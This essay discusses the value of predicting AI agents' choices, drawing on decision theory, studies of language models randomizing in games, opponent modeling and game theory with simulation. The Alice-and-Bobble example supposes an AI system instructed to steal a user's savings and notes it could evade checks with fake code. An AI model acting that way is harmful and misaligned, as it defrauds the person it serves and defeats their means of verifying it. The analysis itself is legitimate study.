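*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer in which a seller profits only by predicting the buyer's choice. The seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both the buyer and the seller believe that her prediction is right 75% of the time.

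The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly. At 75% accuracy, the seller's expected profit on each sale is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. At accuracy q, the expected profit is 3q − 2 dollars, so each extra percentage point of accuracy adds three cents per sale, as in the pricing example.

A buyer who follows causal decision theory accepts this losing offer. The choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so the buyer estimates their contents without treating the choice as evidence. Because the seller leaves at most one box empty, the two boxes' chances of containing money add up to at least 100%. At least one box must then have a chance of 50% or more, so that box seems worth at least $1.50. After paying for it, the buyer does treat the choice as evidence and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty. Evidential decision theory treats the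 choice as evidence from the start, so it recommends buying nothing.

The seller can profit even if she is right only 55% of the time instead of 75%, by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The better box still seems to be worth at least $1.05, and she makes an average of 5.5 cents per sale.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer is certain to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A causal decision theorist expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so they pay the $0.20, even though they could refuse both offers and lose nothing.

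These results hold only if the buyer follows causal decision theory, cares only about the average amount of money, knows the rules and has no way to randomize that the seller can't predict. Most current language models may not meet these conditions. Nearly all of those in the surveys of Newcomb's problem gave the one-box answer, and theories that recommend one-boxing also recommend declining this offer.

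The main objection is that a buyer could toss a coin to choose between the boxes, finding $3 half the time and gaining $0.50 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a buyer who follows orthodox causal decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss. If one box seems better, the buyer picks it, and if they seem equally good, tossing a coin is no better than picking either one. A seller who could see the buyer toss a coin could also empty both boxes in response. And if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

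### Whether language models can make themselves unpredictable

A language model that samples its tokens chooses partly at random, which might protect it against a predictor. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this with a game in which a predictable player loses money. Two players, Row and Column, each choose between two actions. Row generally earns more when the actions match, and Column earns more when they differ. With a base prize of $100, the payoffs in one version are as follows, with Row's first.

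| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, despite the $800 prize. If Row played Top more often, Column could profit by always playing Right. Column earns an average of $150 with either action against an even mix, but can earn $200 if Row always plays Top.

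Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prizes were hypothetical. All six played Top 95% to 99.7% of the time in this version of the game when they reasoned before choosing. Many understood the problem, and in all 16 of the Gemma replies that Foster read, the model worked out the correct mix but then found a reason to pick one action.

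Foster then offered the models a tool that returned random numbers. Haiku used it in nearly every decision. Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes for matching on Top and Bottom were equal, but in only 7% when the prize for Top was larger.

To find out what an opponent could gain even when the models had this tool, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves, used one to choose the opponent's best action, and used the other to measure how much that action earned. The result therefore measures the value of a prediction. The opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, but showed no clear gain against Haiku and GPT-6 Luna. It needed only 20 replies per prompt for the open-weight models and five for the commercial ones. However, it had seen replies to exactly the same prompts, and Foster did not test whether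 what it learned carries over to other situations.

A model can also be predictable when it seems to choose evenly. In another of Foster's tasks, the models had to choose each of two letters with 50% probability and could see their previous choices. Five of the six chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they switched letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time. A predictor who always guessed a switch would usually have been right.

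Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had a language model play 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten bots built to find and exploit patterns. Only the bots could see the whole history of both players' moves. When the model chose its moves freely, it lost consistently. Telling it to choose at random helped, but it still lost on average.

The model's average score rose to about zero when Misaki and Akiba told it to write a random string first and use that to choose a move. It could, for example, add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by three and take the remainder. If the codes add up to 1,000, the remainder is 1, which might stand for paper. Small biases in the characters tend to cancel out in the sum, so the move is harder to predict than one the model picks directly.

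This simple change in the prompt removed the bots' advantage without any outside source of randomness. The model must be able to do the arithmetic, though, and Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may fail at it. The method also wouldn't protect a model against an exact replay, which would reproduce the string too.

A predictor that can read a model's next-token probabilities doesn't need to study its past moves. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), an adversary used these probabilities to find the model's most likely move and played the move that would beat it. Models did worse against this adversary if they had been through alignment, the further training that turns a plain text predictor into an assistant. Alignment may therefore make a model easier to exploit as well as more useful as an agent.

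### Losses that need no forecast

A model can also lose to an opponent that makes no predictions. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six older models played 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against two bots that mostly followed fixed rules. The moves had unequal payoffs.

| Bot's usual rule | Models' average lead in points | Humans' average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a winning move; after a loss, play the move that beats its last one | +14.56 | +6.30 |
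| After a win, play the move that its last one beats; repeat a losing move | −15.56 | +24.72 |

Both results are explained by the models' habit of often switching, after a loss, to the move that their last one would have beaten. For example, a model that plays rock and loses to paper switches to scissors. This wins against the bot that repeats a winning move, since scissors beats paper. But the second bot switches from paper to rock after a win, so the model loses again, and it can lose many rounds in a row if it keeps following its habit. The humans adapted to the second bot and beat it easily.

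The scores show that the models failed to predict a simple opponent. They don't measure what a predictor could gain, because these bots did not forecast anything. A predictor who knew about the models' habit could have used it deliberately, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test such a predictor.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, models acted as travel assistants and chose hotel rooms for a user. The choices of three larger models implied that they would pay HK$849 to HK$1,874 extra for access to the hotel's club, compared with HK$437 for human guests in an earlier study. Part of the difference came from the wording. Removing a phrase about breakfast and evening cocktails lowered the amount for Llama 3.3 70B from HK$1,874 to HK$864.

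A hotel could profit from this bias by describing its club at length and charging every AI agent more for access. It would need to know how the models behave on average, but not which agent will accept which offer. The researchers fitted their formulas to all the choices and held none back for testing, so they measured a bias, not forecast accuracy. In the pricing example, learning about the bias would be like learning that most agents accept the high price. The seller would earn more, but forecasting each agent's decision might then add less to its earnings.

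Information about the user had an even larger effect. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room raised the implied value of club access to between 6 and 10 times its original level. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheaper room. A seller who knew the user was a student could have predicted all of Gemini's choices without running any model, so learning about the agent's instructions may be worth more than a better forecasting method.

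### When modeling an opponent doesn't pay

Predicting an opponent takes computation, and it does not always improve play enough to justify that computation. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of language-model players in two simplified card games, Leduc Hold'em and Goofspiel, and in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. The opponents had fixed styles, such as aggressive or cautious play. The table shows the average payoff per game for four of the players.

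| Player | Leduc Hold'em | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| The same model with an estimate of the opponent's style | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| EMO, which keeps detailed models of its opponents | 0.319 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

Adding an estimate of the opponent's style helped in two of the three games. EMO used far more tokens than SAGE and earned less than the plain model in every game. SAGE starts from an equilibrium strategy, which is hard to exploit, and departs from it only when the opponent's behavior justifies doing so. It also combines an estimate based on the opponent's whole record with one based on recent games, so it can detect changes in the opponent's behavior. Each player played only 60 games against each opponent, so small differences in the table may be due to luck.

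The opponents in this part of the study did not learn to counter SAGE. Chen and colleagues also had SAGE play against the other players, some of which adapted as well, and in Leduc Hold'em it made a profit against only five of ten. An advantage over a predictable opponent may therefore shrink when the opponent is also trying to predict.

### When the target responds to the forecast

The formula for net value assumes that the target's behavior is fixed, but the owners of the buying agents might notice that the seller charges more to agents that seem willing to pay. They could then tell their agents to refuse high prices. If the share of agents that accept the high price fell from 50% to 20%, the value of a perfect forecast would drop from $1.50 to $0.60 per deal, and an 80% accurate forecast would be worthless. If every agent refused, the seller would charge them all the low price and have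 no use for a forecast.

Refusing the high price hurts the buying agents if the forecasts are sometimes wrong, because an agent shown that price by mistake will leave without a deal. But if the forecasts are accurate, a reputation for refusing gets the agents the low price, so they do better by being predictable than by choosing at random.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when both sides take the forecast into account. In its main example, Alice can hand her $100,000 in savings to an AI system made by a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, the two sides share a $50,000 profit, but Bobble could have told it to steal everything. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

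| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble steals |
|---|---|---|
| Alice hands over the money | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice expects Bobble to steal if she trusts it, so she walks away and both of them get nothing. Suppose Bobble now gives her access to the system's code, and she can pay $7,000 to simulate it and learn what it will do. This creates a second equilibrium, in which Alice simulates the system five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while Bobble steals with a probability of 7%.

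Neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If Alice trusts the system blindly, she has a 7% chance of losing $100,000, which costs her $7,000 on average. The simulation also costs $7,000. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. If it decides to steal, it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't check, which also averages $25,000. Compared with walking away, Alice gains an average of $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

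Kovařík and colleagues prove that this balance holds in general. They define the value of simulation as how much more the simulator could earn by knowing the other player's action in advance, which is the $1.50 in the pricing example. If a player sometimes but not always simulates in equilibrium, the value of simulation must equal its cost. If the value were higher, she would always simulate, and if it were lower, she never would.

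A lower price therefore doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If the simulation cost $1,000 instead of $7,000, she would still use it five times out of six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between stealing and cooperating, but Bobble would steal only 1% of the time. With these payoffs, the equilibrium exists for any cost up to $20,000. Above that, simulation would be worthwhile only if Bobble stole so often that Alice would prefer to walk away.

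Simulation doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when it takes few resources. As long as it takes any, there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble would steal and Alice walks away. If Alice is sure that Bobble will steal, she would learn nothing from a simulation and has no reason to run one.

Both players gain from simulation if a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, some equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. Their proof excludes some games in which the simulator's best responses tie. Newcomb's problem has a similar structure, since an agent who can be trusted to take one box gets the million dollars. But philosophers usually assume that the predictor follows a fixed rule, whereas Alice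 decides whether a prediction is worth the reduction in her payoff.

If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In some games, simulation can hurt even the simulator, as in the example with the following payoffs, where the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always does better with Left, so the row player chooses Down and gets 2. If the row player always simulates, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will see this and respond with Up. The row player then gets 1 instead of 2, because the column player has gained the power to commit to a choice. The buying agents known to refuse high prices gain the same power over the seller.

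Simulation can also make both players worse off. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a profitable business together, and one would protect the money with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first would refuse to start the business.

The theory assumes that a simulation shows exactly what the other player will do, including the result of any random choice. It also assumes that the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation and that its owner won't replace it afterward. Bobble could break these assumptions by, for example, giving Alice fake code. A real simulation of a language model is less reliable, which makes the simulation less valuable to Alice and could make stealing more attractive to Bobble.

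### Gains from being predictable

The owner of a predictable agent can benefit in more ordinary ways, such as cheaper testing. At $0.136 per run, a firm would pay $27,200 to run its support agent 20 times on each of 10,000 complaints. If the agent always made the same decision on the same complaint, one run per complaint would be enough, and the test would cost $1,360. The firm could spend some of the savings on testing more kinds of complaint.

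Predictability also makes it easier for others to rely on an agent. Bobble shares its code with Alice because being predictable earns it an average of $25,000 that it couldn't get otherwise. A supplier might accept a large order from a purchasing agent without a deposit if the supplier could check how the agent handles payment.

An owner may want an agent to be predictable in some decisions and unpredictable in others. A purchasing agent can benefit if suppliers know that it always pays for what it orders, but it can lose money if they can predict the highest price it would accept. When the owner knows the right probabilities, Foster recommends giving the model both those exact probabilities and a random-number tool. In Foster's tests, models given both came within about one to three percentage points of the required probabilities on average, which is roughly the error expected from chance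 alone.
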